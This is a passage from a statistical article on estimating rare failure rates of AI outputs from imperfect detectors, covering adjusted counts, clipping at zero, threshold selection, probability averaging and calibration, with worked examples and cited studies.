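Each additional false flag in the validation sample lowers the estimate by about 125 per million, which is more than the true rate. With 11 or more false flags, the estimate is negative. The chance of this is 42%, or about 39% if the number of deployment flags also varies. The developer gets close to the right answer only with exactly 10 false flags, which happens about one time in eight.

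If the true rate is close to zero and the estimator is right on average, some estimates have to be negative to balance those that are too high. A very negative estimate, however, suggests a problem with the measured FPR. Suppose the detector had flagged 30 of the 10,000 labelled non-failures, an FPR of 0.003, but only 0.00108 of the deployment outputs. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. The labelled non-failures are probably harder for the detector than ordinary traffic, in which case the measured FPR does not apply to the deployment.

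Negative estimates are even more common when the validation sample is tiny. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether titles recommended by language models were in a catalogue. On Amazon's catalogue, the corrected rates ranged from 44.4% to 65.4%, and the correction didn't change the ordering of the catalogues. On MovieLens, a film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper calls the correction unusable on MovieLens.

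### Clipping at zero

The usual response to a negative estimate is to report zero. Forman limits the adjusted count to the range from zero to the total number of items, and Vaz and colleagues do the same with proportions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to estimate how often pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The classifier had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs in the validation sample, an FPR of 3.2%, so the study set the corrected rate to zero whenever the classifier matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs. That cut-off is very uncertain, because 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a true FPR from about 0.7% to 9%.

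Clipping helps with a single estimate. The true rate cannot be negative, so raising a negative estimate to zero always brings it closer to the truth. Vaz and colleagues note that this gives the clipped estimator a smaller squared error than the unclipped one. Their error bound also requires clipping, because otherwise an estimated J close to zero can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

Clipping biases the average estimate upward, because it raises negative estimates to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the standing example, the unclipped estimate averages 100 failures per million over repeated validation samples, and the clipped one averages about 215. If the deployment contained no failures, the clipped estimate would still average about 160.

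If a developer tracked 100 categories of failure that never occur, with a separate validation sample of this size for each, the average of the unclipped estimates would probably be within 80 per million of zero. The average of the clipped estimates would be near 160 per million, and adding categories would make the developer more confident in that figure without bringing it closer to zero. It is therefore better to average the estimates first and clip the result afterwards, if at all.

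Averaging over time raises another problem, because a developer normally measures the error rates once and reuses them every week. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that one validation sample can also serve several models, provided the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Reuse saves labels, but every estimate then contains the same error in the FPR. If the validation sample happened to contain 7 false flags, the weekly estimates would look precise but all be wrong, clustering around 475 per million with a standard deviation of only about 41. With 13 false flags, they would cluster around −275 per million, and after clipping the developer would see zero every week.

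The shared error cancels when the developer subtracts one week's estimate from another's, as a steady FPR does in the raw flag rates, provided neither estimate has been clipped. Suppose failures rise from 100 to 300 per million and the validation sample contained 13 false flags. The unclipped estimate rises from about −275 to −75. Neither number is a possible failure rate, but the difference of 200 equals the true increase, with a standard error of about 60. The clipped estimates are zero in both weeks, so they don't show the increase. A monitoring system should therefore store the unclipped values even if its dashboard shows the clipped ones.

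### When the correction hardly matters

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the adjusted count at a much higher prevalence in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. Agent skills are packages of instructions and code that users add to an AI agent. They used a pipeline of pattern matching and language models to scan 31,132 skills from two online marketplaces for security vulnerabilities, and it flagged 26.1%. Two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. The pipeline caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 others, so its TPR is 82.5% and its FPR is 5.8%. The correction raises the estimate from 26.1% to 26.5%.

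The change is small partly because the pipeline's FPR is low, as Liu and colleagues explain, and partly because of how many skills were vulnerable. With these error rates, missed vulnerabilities and false alarms cancel out when 25% of skills are vulnerable, and the marketplaces happened to be close to that figure. If only 5% of skills had been vulnerable, the same pipeline would have flagged 9.7%, nearly twice the true rate.

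The correction widened the uncertainty more than it moved the estimate. Without it, the sampling error of a proportion based on 31,132 skills is about half a percentage point either way. Liu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 23.1% to 30.2%, which accounts for errors in the TPR and FPR but not for the sampling of skills. However, the formula they describe gives a wider interval, from about 21.5% to 31.5%. Including the sampling error would hardly change it, because the marketplace sample is so large.

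In the same study, the pipeline flagged only 209 skills (0.7%) for prompt injection, meaning instructions that manipulate the agent into ignoring its constraints. Liu and colleagues publish this rate uncorrected. Their validation sample had 37 positive skills and 163 negatives for this category. The reported precision of 89.2% and recall of 78.4% imply three or four false alarms among the negatives, or an FPR of about 2%. That is well above the flag rate, so the adjusted count would be about −2%.

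Sampling error in those few false alarms could explain much of that result. But the validation sample also had 37 skills with prompt injections out of 200, when a prevalence of about 1% would give about two. The labelled skills or the labelling standards probably differed from what the pipeline encountered in the marketplaces. If so, a correction based on these labels would be unreliable even with many more of them.

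### A judge that misses most cases

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) studies authoritarian attitudes in 17 language models and applies the adjusted count to its two free-text tests. In the first, the models responded to statements from psychological questionnaires. Three judge models rated each response, which counted as authoritarian only if all three rated it so. Requiring agreement kept the FPR to 0.03 but also lowered the TPR to 0.38. J is therefore 0.35, and each percentage point of error in the flag rate becomes almost three points in the estimate.

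The resulting intervals are very wide. For the Russian model GigaChat, the estimated share of authoritarian responses is 79%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 100%. Einwiller and colleagues compute these intervals by resampling the human labels as well as the models' responses, so the width also reflects uncertainty about the judges.

The results near zero show signs of clipping. For authoritarian aggression alone, the estimate was exactly 0.0% for 7 of the 17 models. With an FPR of 0.03, a flag rate of zero gives an adjusted count of about −9%, which clipping would raise to exactly zero. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, the interval also runs from 0.0% to 0.0%. This is because nearly all the resampled estimates were zero or below, and clipping set the negative ones to zero. The interval does not mean that the researchers are certain the model never gives such a response.

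The second test used 1,000 realistic writing requests on political topics, where authoritarian responses were much rarer. This required a very low FPR, so Einwiller and colleagues fine-tuned a judge for the purpose. Its TPR was 0.58 and its FPR rounded to 0.00. The corrected rates for most models were between 0.5% and 3%.

These estimates depend heavily on the FPR being close to zero, and there is little evidence that it is. The researchers trained the judge on four-fifths of 296 labelled responses, which left about 59 for measuring its error rates, of which roughly 41 would have been non-authoritarian. A judge with a true FPR of 5% would have about a 12% chance of making no errors on 41 randomly chosen negatives. The sample contained extra responses that another model had marked as authoritarian, so its negatives were probably harder than average, which makes a clean result on them somewhat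 stronger evidence of a low FPR. But even an FPR of 1% would account for all the flags behind a prevalence estimate of 1%, because at a TPR of 0.58 that estimate corresponds to a flag rate of only 0.6%.

Resampling would not reveal the problem. If the judge made no false alarms on the held-out responses, it makes none in any resample of them, so the interval is computed as if the FPR were known to be zero.

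### A judge that flags nothing

*Catching One in Five* describes an agent that takes food and drink orders, monitored by an automated check built around a language-model judge. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the check flagged none, but people reading the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. When the flag rate is zero, the formula has no signal to correct. The numerator of the adjusted count is then minus the FPR, so the estimate is zero if the FPR is zero and negative otherwise. After clipping, the reported failure rate is 0% in either case.

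The paper is right that this 0% does not bound the true rate. The ordering agent's check had caught none of the 23 defects, so its TPR for defects of this kind was close to zero. J was therefore also close to zero, and the check would have flagged about as many conversations whether defects were common or absent. Zero flags can be informative when the detector is known to catch most failures. If its TPR, measured on labelled failures, were 0.80, no flags in a million outputs would be excellent evidence that failures were extremely rare.

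The cause was an engineering decision to have the check fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge scored each conversation on three aspects of quality and could add a written note about a suspected bug, but the check ignored both the scores and the notes. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote such notes for 125, and the check flagged none. The notes could themselves serve as a detector, but the developer would first have to label enough conversations with and without defects to find out how often the judge writes a note about each kind.

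## Choosing the detector threshold for an adjusted count

Each threshold on a detector's scores has its own TPR, FPR and flag rate, and therefore its own adjusted count. If label shift holds and the developer knows the error rates, all of these counts are right on average and differ only in how noisy they are. The noise comes from subtracting many false positives when a lenient threshold flags many outputs, and from dividing by a small J when a strict threshold flags few.

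The best threshold for counting may therefore be a poor one for classifying. *Computing a Count of Cases in a Class* (Forman and Suermondt, 2009), a Hewlett-Packard patent, acknowledges that the threshold it selects can improve the total even when it classifies individual cases less accurately.

### Forman's rules

Forman proposed several rules for choosing the threshold. Four are now standard, and the Python library of quantifiers described in *QuaPy* (2021) implements all four.

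- **X** picks the threshold at which the FPR equals the miss rate, 1 − TPR. This avoids the tails of both score distributions, where a few examples determine the estimated rates.
- **Max** picks the threshold with the largest J. Dividing by a large J amplifies errors in the flag rate and the FPR as little as possible.
- **T50** picks the threshold whose TPR is closest to 0.5. It is meant for cases where positives are the minority, and stays away from the tails of the TPR curve only.
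- **Median Sweep** computes an adjusted count at every threshold where J exceeds 1/4 and reports the median, so a few wild estimates do little harm. (QuaPy calls this version MS2. Its plain MS uses all thresholds.)

These rules were designed to deal with a shortage of positives in the training data. González and colleagues explain that this shortage lowers the classifier's TPR, which makes J small and the correction unstable. Forman and Suermondt give an extreme example, in which a classifier trained on about 2% positives flags nothing at its default threshold. Its TPR and FPR are both zero, so the adjusted count is zero divided by zero. Lowering the threshold makes J large enough to use.

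Median Sweep has done well in later tests. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021), which ran more than five million trials, places it in the leading group for two-class problems, though no method was best in every case. Kloos and colleagues report that one less favourable comparison used a version of QuaPy with a bug in its Median Sweep code.

But scarce training positives and rare deployment failures are different problems. A developer with enriched data may have plenty of labelled failures even when only one output in 10,000 is a failure in deployment. Forman's rules mostly allow more false positives in exchange for a larger J, and false positives are the main source of noise at that prevalence.

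### The threshold with the least noise

If the developer knows the TPR and FPR at each threshold exactly, only the deployment term of the variance remains. With the number of failures held fixed, it combines the chance variation in true positives with that in false positives, and equals 1/N times

[π·TPR(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)·FPR(1 − FPR)] / J².

The best threshold minimises this expression. *Minimizing Uncertainty in Prevalence Estimates* (Patrone and Kearsley, 2022) instead minimises r(1 − r)/J², where r is the flag rate. This also includes chance variation in the number of failures, which adds the same amount, π(1 − π), at every threshold, so the same threshold minimises both.

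When failures are very rare and false positives still cause most of the noise, the expression is close to FPR/TPR². A stricter threshold that halves the TPR is then better if it cuts the FPR by more than a factor of four.

Suppose the detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for non-failures and 3 for failures. This is a good detector, because a random failure outscores a random non-failure 98% of the time. The deployment has a million outputs, of which 100 are failures. At a threshold t, the TPR is the area under the failure curve to the right of t, and the FPR is the corresponding area under the non-failure curve.

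| Threshold | Rule | TPR | False positives per million non-failures | J | Standard error, per million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Max and X | 0.933 | 66,807 | 0.866 | 288 |
| 2.0 | | 0.841 | 22,750 | 0.819 | 182 |
| 2.5 | | 0.691 | 6,210 | 0.685 | 115 |
| 3.0 | T50 | 0.500 | 1,350 | 0.499 | 74 |
| 3.5 | | 0.309 | 233 | 0.308 | 52 |
| 4.1 | least noise | 0.136 | 21 | 0.136 | 42 |
| 4.5 | | 0.067 | 3.4 | 0.067 | 46 |
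| 5.0 | | 0.023 | 0.3 | 0.023 | 70 |

The Max rule gives the largest J but also the largest error, nearly three times the true rate. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 4.1 divides J by about six but reduces the standard deviation of the number of false positives from 250 to 4.5. Above 4.1, the detector catches so few failures that chance variation in the number caught becomes the main source of error.

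A developer can end up at Max without choosing it, because on balanced training data, a calibrated detector's usual cut-off of 0.5 is the point where J is largest. In this example, that cut-off corresponds to a threshold of 1.5.

The best threshold rises as failures become rarer. It is 1.5 when half the outputs are failures, 1.9 at 20%, 2.8 at 1%, 3.5 at 0.1% and 4.1 at 0.01%. Max is therefore the best choice when half the outputs are failures, and T50 is close to the best when about 1% are, but neither was designed for a failure rate of 0.01%.

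*Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (2021) shows that maximum likelihood, which uses every score without a threshold, reaches the theoretical lower limit on variance in large samples. Here that limit is a standard error of about 34 per million, compared with 43 for the best single threshold. Both figures include chance variation in the number of failures. A well-chosen threshold therefore achieves most of the available precision, while Max loses most of it.

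### Choosing without knowing the prevalence

The criterion depends on π, the unknown prevalence. Patrone and Kearsley suggest starting from a guess, estimating the prevalence, and using the estimate to choose a new threshold. They do not expect this procedure to converge in a strict mathematical sense, but think it should give reasonable estimates. In an earlier paper, *Classification Under Uncertainty* (2020), they used a similar procedure for classification at a true prevalence of 1 in 10,001, starting from a threshold suited to a prevalence of 50%.

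A rough guess at the prevalence is usually enough, because the standard error changes little near its minimum. In the worked example, every threshold from 3.7 to 4.5 gives a standard error within about 11% of the smallest. A developer who assumed a prevalence of 0.1%, ten times too high, would choose 3.5 and get a standard error of 52 instead of 42. It is better to start from a low guess, because assuming 50% would be far worse. The developer would then choose a threshold of 1.5, and about a third of the time the first estimate would be negative, which gives no guidance for choosing the next threshold.

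In *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, Tasche (2019) also chose the threshold that minimised the variance, in simulations with 5% and 20% positives. Adjusted counts without further tuning gave the longest confidence intervals of the methods in that study. The choice of threshold makes a larger difference when failures are rare, but these prevalences are too high to show how large.

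### Median Sweep and Continuous Sweep

In the worked example, Median Sweep's rule that J must exceed 1/4 keeps thresholds between −0.67 and 3.67. This excludes the best threshold, but that alone loses little precision, since the standard error at 3.67 is only 47 per million. Most of the loss comes from the thresholds the rule keeps. Kloos and colleagues define the method with one threshold at each score in the deployment sample, and nearly all of those scores belong to non-failures. About 91% of the thresholds that pass the rule would therefore lie below 1.5, where every estimate is noisier than Max's. QuaPy's code takes its thresholds from the labelled scores instead, which would reduce that share to half if half the validation sample were failures.

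Another problem with the code is that if no threshold passes the rule, it sets the TPR to 1 and the FPR to 0, which leaves the count uncorrected.

Kloos and colleagues designed Continuous Sweep to put Median Sweep on a firmer theoretical footing. It works as follows:

1. Fit a smooth distribution, such as a normal curve, to the labelled scores of each class. The areas above t under the two curves give the TPR and FPR at every threshold t.
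2. Find the interval of thresholds in which J is at least some cut-off.
3. Compute the adjusted count at every point of the interval and take the mean, which is the area under the curve of estimates divided by the length of the interval.

Replacing the median with a mean makes the method easy to analyse. If the two distributions are known, the adjusted count is unbiased at each threshold, so its mean over the interval is unbiased too. Kloos and colleagues also derive the variance of this mean, accounting for the correlation between estimates at different thresholds, which arises because they all use the same outputs. They then choose the cut-off that minimises this variance, instead of using Forman's fixed 1/4.

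The first simulation used normal scores with known distributions, in 54 combinations of sample size, spread and prevalence. Continuous Sweep with the derived cut-off had a smaller error than Median Sweep in all 54. In the second simulation, the distributions had to be estimated from 100 or 1,000 labelled examples. Continuous Sweep with the derived cut-off had the smallest error of the sweep methods in 211 of 324 combinations, and Continuous Sweep with the old cut-off of 1/4 had the smallest in the others. In the third simulation, where the scores were skewed, Continuous Sweep still had a smaller error than Median Sweep when it fitted skewed curves, but with normal curves it became less accurate than Median Sweep as the skew increased. An expectation-maximisation method that uses predicted probabilities instead of thresholds had a smaller error than every version of both sweep methods in all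 three simulations.

The test prevalences were 30%, 50% and 90%, so the results don't carry over to rare failures. Kloos and colleagues set π to 0.5 when deriving the cut-off because they found that prevalence hardly affected the variance. But when failures are rare, the same variance means a much larger error relative to the true rate. In the worked example, where the two score curves are mirror images, Continuous Sweep has exactly the same variance at every prevalence. With a cut-off of 1/4, its standard error is about 340 per million whether failures make up half of all outputs or one in 10,000. That is less than 0.1% of the true rate in the first case and more than three times the true rate in the second.

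Averaging over only the thresholds where J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, exceeds some cut-off hardly helps, even with a better cut-off. Any cut-off keeps a range of thresholds centred on 1.5, and the best one still leaves a standard error of about 250. The average would have to give most of its weight to strict thresholds, and selecting by J does not favour them.

### Measuring the FPR at a strict threshold

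These standard errors all assume that the detector's error rates are known exactly. If the false positive rate is estimated from 10,000 labelled non-failures, uncertainty about it adds a standard error of about 2,900 per million at Max's threshold, 740 at T50's and 335 at a threshold of 4.1. The last threshold, the strictest of the three, is still the best, but a standard error of 335 per million is far too large for estimating a true failure rate of 100 per million.

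That figure also describes the likely estimates badly. At a threshold of 4.1, the developer expects 0.2 false flags among the 10,000 labelled non-failures and has an 81% chance of seeing none. With no false flags, an average number of deployment flags and the correct TPR, the estimate is about 250 failures per million. One false flag among the labelled non-failures lowers it to about −490, so no possible count gives an estimate close to the true rate of 100. With a looser threshold, the possible estimates are closer together, but their overall spread is wider.

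Fitted curves, as in Continuous Sweep, give an FPR for any threshold, even one above the scores of all labelled non-failures, but that FPR depends on the assumed shape of the tail. Suppose the normal curve describes non-failures well, except that one in 10,000 is an unusual output, perhaps a news report quoting a threat, that scores above 4.1. The labelled sample would contain about one such output, which would hardly change the fitted curve. In deployment, about 100 per million outputs would be of this kind, and they would raise the estimate by about 740 per million.

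### Choosing the threshold and measuring the FPR on the same labels

Searching for a good threshold introduces its own bias. Suppose the developer uses the same 10,000 labelled non-failures to estimate the variance criterion at every threshold, then picks the threshold with the smallest estimate. The estimated FPR drops to zero just above the highest-scoring labelled non-failure, and the criterion drops sharply with it, so the search will pick that threshold.

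The true FPR at that point averages about 0.0001 rather than zero, because a new non-failure has one chance in 10,001 of outscoring all 10,000 labelled ones, whatever the distribution of the scores. That average is as large as π. Even with the TPR known exactly, the adjusted count in the worked example would average about 480 failures per million, when the true number is 100.

QuaPy's threshold rules reuse labels in this way. The code computes the TPR and FPR at each candidate threshold, selects the best one, and corrects the count with the same two numbers. The effect should be milder for Max, since its threshold lies where false positives are plentiful. The bias still has the same direction, because the search tends to pick thresholds whose estimated FPR is low by chance. Forman used cross-validation, which keeps training data out of the scoring, but the search can still pick a threshold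 because of chance variation in the resulting scores.

The developer can avoid selection bias by choosing the threshold on one set of labels and measuring the FPR on another. If they split the 10,000 non-failures in half and set the threshold just above the highest score in the first half, the second half will contain one false flag on average, so the FPR estimate will be very imprecise. If they instead set the threshold in advance, using earlier data or a rough model of the scores, they can use all 10,000 labels to measure the FPR.

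### Relying on the most obvious failures

At a threshold of 4.1, the detector catches about 14 of the 100 failures, and dividing by J multiplies that number by more than seven. Counting the other 86 depends entirely on the assumption that the detector catches the same share of failures in deployment as in the labelled data.

Suppose that 20% of the labelled failures are blatant, and that at the strict threshold the detector catches 60% of the blatant failures and 2% of the subtle ones. The overall TPR is then 0.136, as in the table. If only 10% of the failures in deployment are blatant, the true TPR is 0.078, and the adjusted count averages 57 per million instead of 100. At Max's threshold, the detector might catch 98% of the blatant failures and 92% of the subtle ones. The same change in the mix would then lower the average estimate only from 100 to 99, but the estimate would have a standard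 error of 288 even if the FPR were known exactly.

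## Summing predicted probabilities after training on enriched data

A threshold reduces every score to a yes or a no, so an output that barely passes counts as much as one scored near 1. A method called probabilistic classify and count averages the scores instead, which preserves the difference between them. If a detector gives five outputs the probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, they sum to 2, and the estimated prevalence is 2/5.

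Its justification takes one line. If the detector is calibrated in the deployment population, then

π = E[P(Y = 1 | S)] = E[S],

where E is the average over deployment outputs. The first step is the law of total probability and the second is the definition of calibration. The estimate is therefore unbiased at any prevalence, even if the detector classifies badly. But the detector has to be calibrated in deployment, and one trained on enriched data usually isn't.

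### A floor under the estimate

Write m₁ for the average score of failures and m₀ for the average score of non-failures. The expected average over the deployment is

(1 − π)·m₀ + π·m₁ = m₀ + (m₁ − m₀)·π.

This is the equation for the flag rate with m₀ in place of the FPR and m₁ in place of the TPR. If the predicted probability averages 0.02 for non-failures and 0.80 for failures, the expected estimate is 2.0078% when 100 outputs per million are failures and 2% when none are. The estimate can fall below 2% only by chance, and only slightly in a sample of a million outputs.

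Tasche (2014), in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, shows where the floor comes from. Let ρ be the prevalence in the enriched data, and suppose the scores are calibrated there. Under label shift, the average score in deployment is

ρ·(1 − R²) + π·R²,

where R² is the variance of the scores in the enriched data divided by ρ(1 − ρ). R² is 0 if every output gets the same score and 1 if the scores separate the classes perfectly. The estimate is thus a weighted average of the enriched prevalence and the true one, with a floor of ρ(1 − R²).

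The detector whose scores follow two normal curves three standard deviations apart has an R² of 0.80 when its scores are converted to probabilities calibrated on balanced data. The floor is then 9.9%, about a thousand times a true rate of 0.01%. Lowering the floor to 0.01% would require an R² of 0.9998.

The average score still gives an upper limit on π. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) proves that if the average score among failures is at least a, then π is at most the overall average score divided by a. With an overall average of 0.02 and a = 0.80, π cannot exceed 2.5%. The lower limit is zero unless the overall average is higher than non-failures alone could produce.

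### The prior correction

Bayes' rule makes the odds that an output is a failure equal to the prior odds times a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the output's features are among failures than among non-failures. Under label shift the likelihood ratio is the same in the enriched data and in deployment. Dividing one set of odds by the other cancels it and leaves

s* / (1 − s*) = s / (1 − s) × [π / (1 − π)] / [ρ / (1 − ρ)],

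where s is the original score and s* the corrected one. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, use the same rule for medical scores, many of which come from deliberately balanced training data.

With balanced training data and π = 0.0001, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) corrects to odds of 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.0009. If 20% of the training data had been failures, the same score would correct to about 0.0036, because a score of 0.9 is stronger evidence of failure when failures were less common in the training data.

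The correction depends heavily on scores very close to 1. A balanced-data score of 0.999 becomes 9%, and 0.9999 becomes 50%. To confirm that a score of 0.9999 is accurate, the developer would have to check that only one in 10,000 balanced-data outputs with that score is a non-failure, and few validation samples are large enough to show this.

On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts the same number, 9.2 in this example, from every score. Nobody chose a training prevalence for a prompted language-model judge, so ρ is unknown and the developer has to infer the prior implied by the judge's scores. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) used such an implicit prior to correct a language-model classifier, and the classifier's calibration error after a moderate change in prevalence fell on two text datasets.

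### The correction needs the answer

The formula contains π, so the developer has to assume a value for it. Scores corrected to an assumed prevalence are calibrated in a population with that prevalence, so Tasche's formula applies again with the assumed value in place of ρ. The average of the corrected scores therefore lies between the assumed prevalence and the true one. The table shows this for the normal-curve detector when the true prevalence is always 100 failures per million.

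| Assumed failures per million | Average corrected score, per million | Weight on the truth (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 98,700 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 5,210 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 781 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.02 |

When failures are rare, the estimate depends mostly on how many failures the developer assumes. A developer who assumes 1,000 failures gets an estimate of 781, and one who assumes 10 gets 12 from the same outputs. Both might take the estimate's closeness to their assumption as confirmation that the assumption was right.

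Even a correct assumption makes a poor monitor. If the developer assumes 100 per million and the true number doubles to 200, the average rises only to 109. (Repeating the correction, with each answer as the next assumption, is the idea behind a separate family of maximum-likelihood estimators.)

### When the average is right

In 2005, Forman included summing probabilities in a short list of "non-solutions" because probability estimates depend on the class distribution, so a calibrated detector stops being calibrated whenever that distribution changes. Later experiments mostly support this objection. In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) compared a probability-weighted estimator with quantification methods for measuring how a classifier treats demographic groups when group membership is unrecorded. The quantification methods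 did better in five experimental set-ups.

But Forman's objection depends on label shift. Under covariate shift, the chance of failure given an output's features stays fixed, so calibrated probabilities remain correct and their average estimates π without correction.

Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, argue that this is the normal situation when people label text. An annotator reads the text before labelling it, so the label depends on the text. They contrast this with labels that precede the text, such as who wrote it. They trained classifiers on older documents and estimated proportions in newer ones, and they chose model settings by calibration rather than classification performance. For news articles labelled by theme and product reviews labelled as helpful or not, the averaged probabilities had the lowest mean error,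 and the adjusted count was worse on average than an uncorrected count. When Card and Smith instead removed tweets of one class to force a large change in proportions, the adjusted count performed much better than the other methods.

Their argument fails when the training data are enriched by label. It would otherwise seem to favour averaging, because harmfulness is also a judgement that someone makes after reading an output. Suppose 1% of the outputs that discuss medication doses are failures. If the developer keeps every failure and one in every 9,999 non-failures, failures make up about 99% of the dose outputs in the training data. Enrichment has greatly changed the relation between features and label, even though the annotators' standards are the same.

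Enriching the data by features avoids this. The developer could oversample outputs that mention doses, or that an older detector scored highly, and then label everything selected. Failures would still make up 1% of the outputs that mention doses. If the detector has access to the features used for selection, its scores can stay calibrated without a prior correction.

Even then, the detector's score may be too crude a summary of the text. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that label shift still holds after a detector reduces the features to a score or a flag, but that a stable relation between features and label generally does not. Suppose real threats and news reports quoting threats both score 0.1. If the news reports are more common in deployment, a smaller share of the outputs scored 0.1 will be failures, even though the same texts still count as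 failures.

### The probabilistic adjusted count

Since the expected average score is linear in π, the developer can solve for π as with the flag rate:

π = (average score − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀).

*Quantification via Probability Estimators* (Bella, Ferri and colleagues, 2010) introduced this method. The values of m₀ and m₁ come from the validation sample. In the example where they are 0.02 and 0.80, a deployment average of 0.020078 gives an estimated failure rate of (0.020078 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or 0.0001. If m₀ is 0 and m₁ is 1, the estimate equals the plain average. Bunse and Morik therefore describe the plain average as an adjusted count that assumes a perfect classifier, in *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Learning to Quantify* (edited by del Coz, González and colleagues, 2022).

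Vaz and colleagues prove that the adjusted estimate converges on π for any score whose average differs between the classes, provided the scores of each class have the same distribution in the labelled data and in deployment. Calibration affects only how noisy the estimate is. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Quantification* (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2019) says that the adjusted version also needs well-calibrated probabilities to be accurate, which is a stricter condition than avoiding bias requires.

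The central limit theorem of Vaz and colleagues also gives the variance. Let v₀ be the variance of the scores among non-failures, N the number of deployment outputs and n₀ the number of labelled non-failures. When non-failures cause most of the noise, as they usually do if failures are rare,

Var ≈ v₀ / (m₁ − m₀)² × (1/N + 1/n₀).

For flags, v₀ is FPR(1 − FPR) and m₁ − m₀ is J, so the averaged scores are less noisy than the flags when √v₀ / (m₁ − m₀) is smaller than √(FPR(1 − FPR)) / J.

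With scores calibrated on balanced data, √v₀ is 0.199 for the normal-curve detector and m₁ − m₀ is 0.803. If m₀ and m₁ are known exactly, the standard error of the failure rate estimated from a million outputs is 248 per million. This is lower than the 288 from counting flags at the usual cut-off of 0.5, but much higher than the 43 from the best single threshold.

The prior correction is useful here. Suppose the developer corrects the scores to an assumed prevalence, recomputes m₀ and m₁ for the corrected scores, and then applies the adjustment. A wrong assumption no longer biases the estimate, because the adjustment removes its effect. It only adds noise:

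- assuming 1% gives a standard error of 71 per million;
- assuming 0.1% or 0.001%, a factor of ten off in either direction, gives 42;
- assuming the true 0.01% gives 34, which is the theoretical limit.

A rough guess is therefore enough to match the best threshold. The correction reduces noise by pushing the moderate scores of non-failures almost to zero. But it does not make up for a shortage of labels. Even with the best assumption, estimating m₀ from 10,000 labelled non-failures adds a standard error of 241 per million, compared with 335 for flags at the strictest threshold considered earlier.

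The choice of score matters more when failures are rare. *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* compares maximum likelihood with matching the average of the raw score. For this detector at a prevalence of 20%, matching averages has a standard deviation only 14% larger than maximum likelihood. At 0.01%, the same formulas give a standard deviation about ten times as large, 333 per million against 34.

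### A long tail of moderate scores

Averaging does worst when many ordinary outputs get intermediate scores. Suppose the standing detector, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.001, gives every flagged output a score of 1 and every missed failure a score of 0.3. Nearly all unflagged non-failures score 0, but some score 0.3.

If 0.1% of non-failures get moderate scores, the averaged scores have a standard error of 40 per million, compared with 41 for the flags. If 5% do, the standard error of the averaged scores rises to 86. The two methods have equal standard errors at about 0.2%. The possible gain from averaging scores is small because the flags already catch most failures and every moderate score on a non-failure adds noise.

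The tail also makes the estimate sensitive to small changes in traffic. If the share of non-failures scoring 0.3 goes from 5.0% to 5.1%, perhaps because users ask more medical questions, the estimate rises by about 355 per million even though the flags do not change.

The published comparisons favour averaging probabilities, but they were made at prevalences where these problems hardly show. On five datasets with 10% to 50% positives, Vaz and colleagues found that probabilities gave a better adjusted count than flags in essentially every scenario. Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani trained on English product reviews and tested on German, French and Japanese ones. The probabilistic adjusted count, combined with one of two cross-language methods, had the lowest absolute and relative errors overall. Their test samples contained 200 reviews each and ranged from 1% to 99% positive, so even the samples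 with the fewest positives had two.

### Checking calibration near zero

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts outputs into bins by score. It then averages the gaps between each bin's average score and its observed failure rate, weighting each bin by its size. The bias of the averaged probabilities cannot exceed this number. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of π = 0.0001 would require a calibration error below 0.00001. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* reports differences of one or two percentage points, and even a tenth of a point is ten times π.

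A low calibration error also doesn't show whether the detector works. A detector that scores every output 0 has a calibration error of only 0.0001, yet it identifies no failures. Flores and colleagues point out that a forecast that gives every case the base rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for decisions.

The bins are too coarse to show how well the scores are calibrated when failures are rare. With 15 bins of equal width, nearly every well-calibrated deployment score falls in the lowest bin, from 0 to 0.067. Card and Smith use three to seven bins with equal numbers of outputs. With seven bins and a million outputs, the top bin holds about 143,000, so its failure rate cannot exceed 0.07% even if it contains all 100 failures. Averaging over that many outputs would hide a handful of badly overconfident scores.

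*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports three more informative numbers alongside the binned error. One is the observed rate minus the average score, which is the error of the averaged probabilities with its sign reversed. The others are the slope and intercept that relate the labels to the scores' log-odds. A change in prevalence alone moves the intercept and leaves the slope at 1. A developer who assumes label shift can therefore check the slope on the enriched validation sample, where failures are plentiful, but needs labels from deployment to check the intercept.

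Igiraneza and colleagues study the same kind of error by adding a constant to every log-odds score and measuring how the prevalence estimate changes. Adding a constant multiplies all low probabilities by almost the same factor. For example, a constant of 0.69 roughly doubles a probability of 0.001 or 0.00001.

### Recalibrating on deployment outputs

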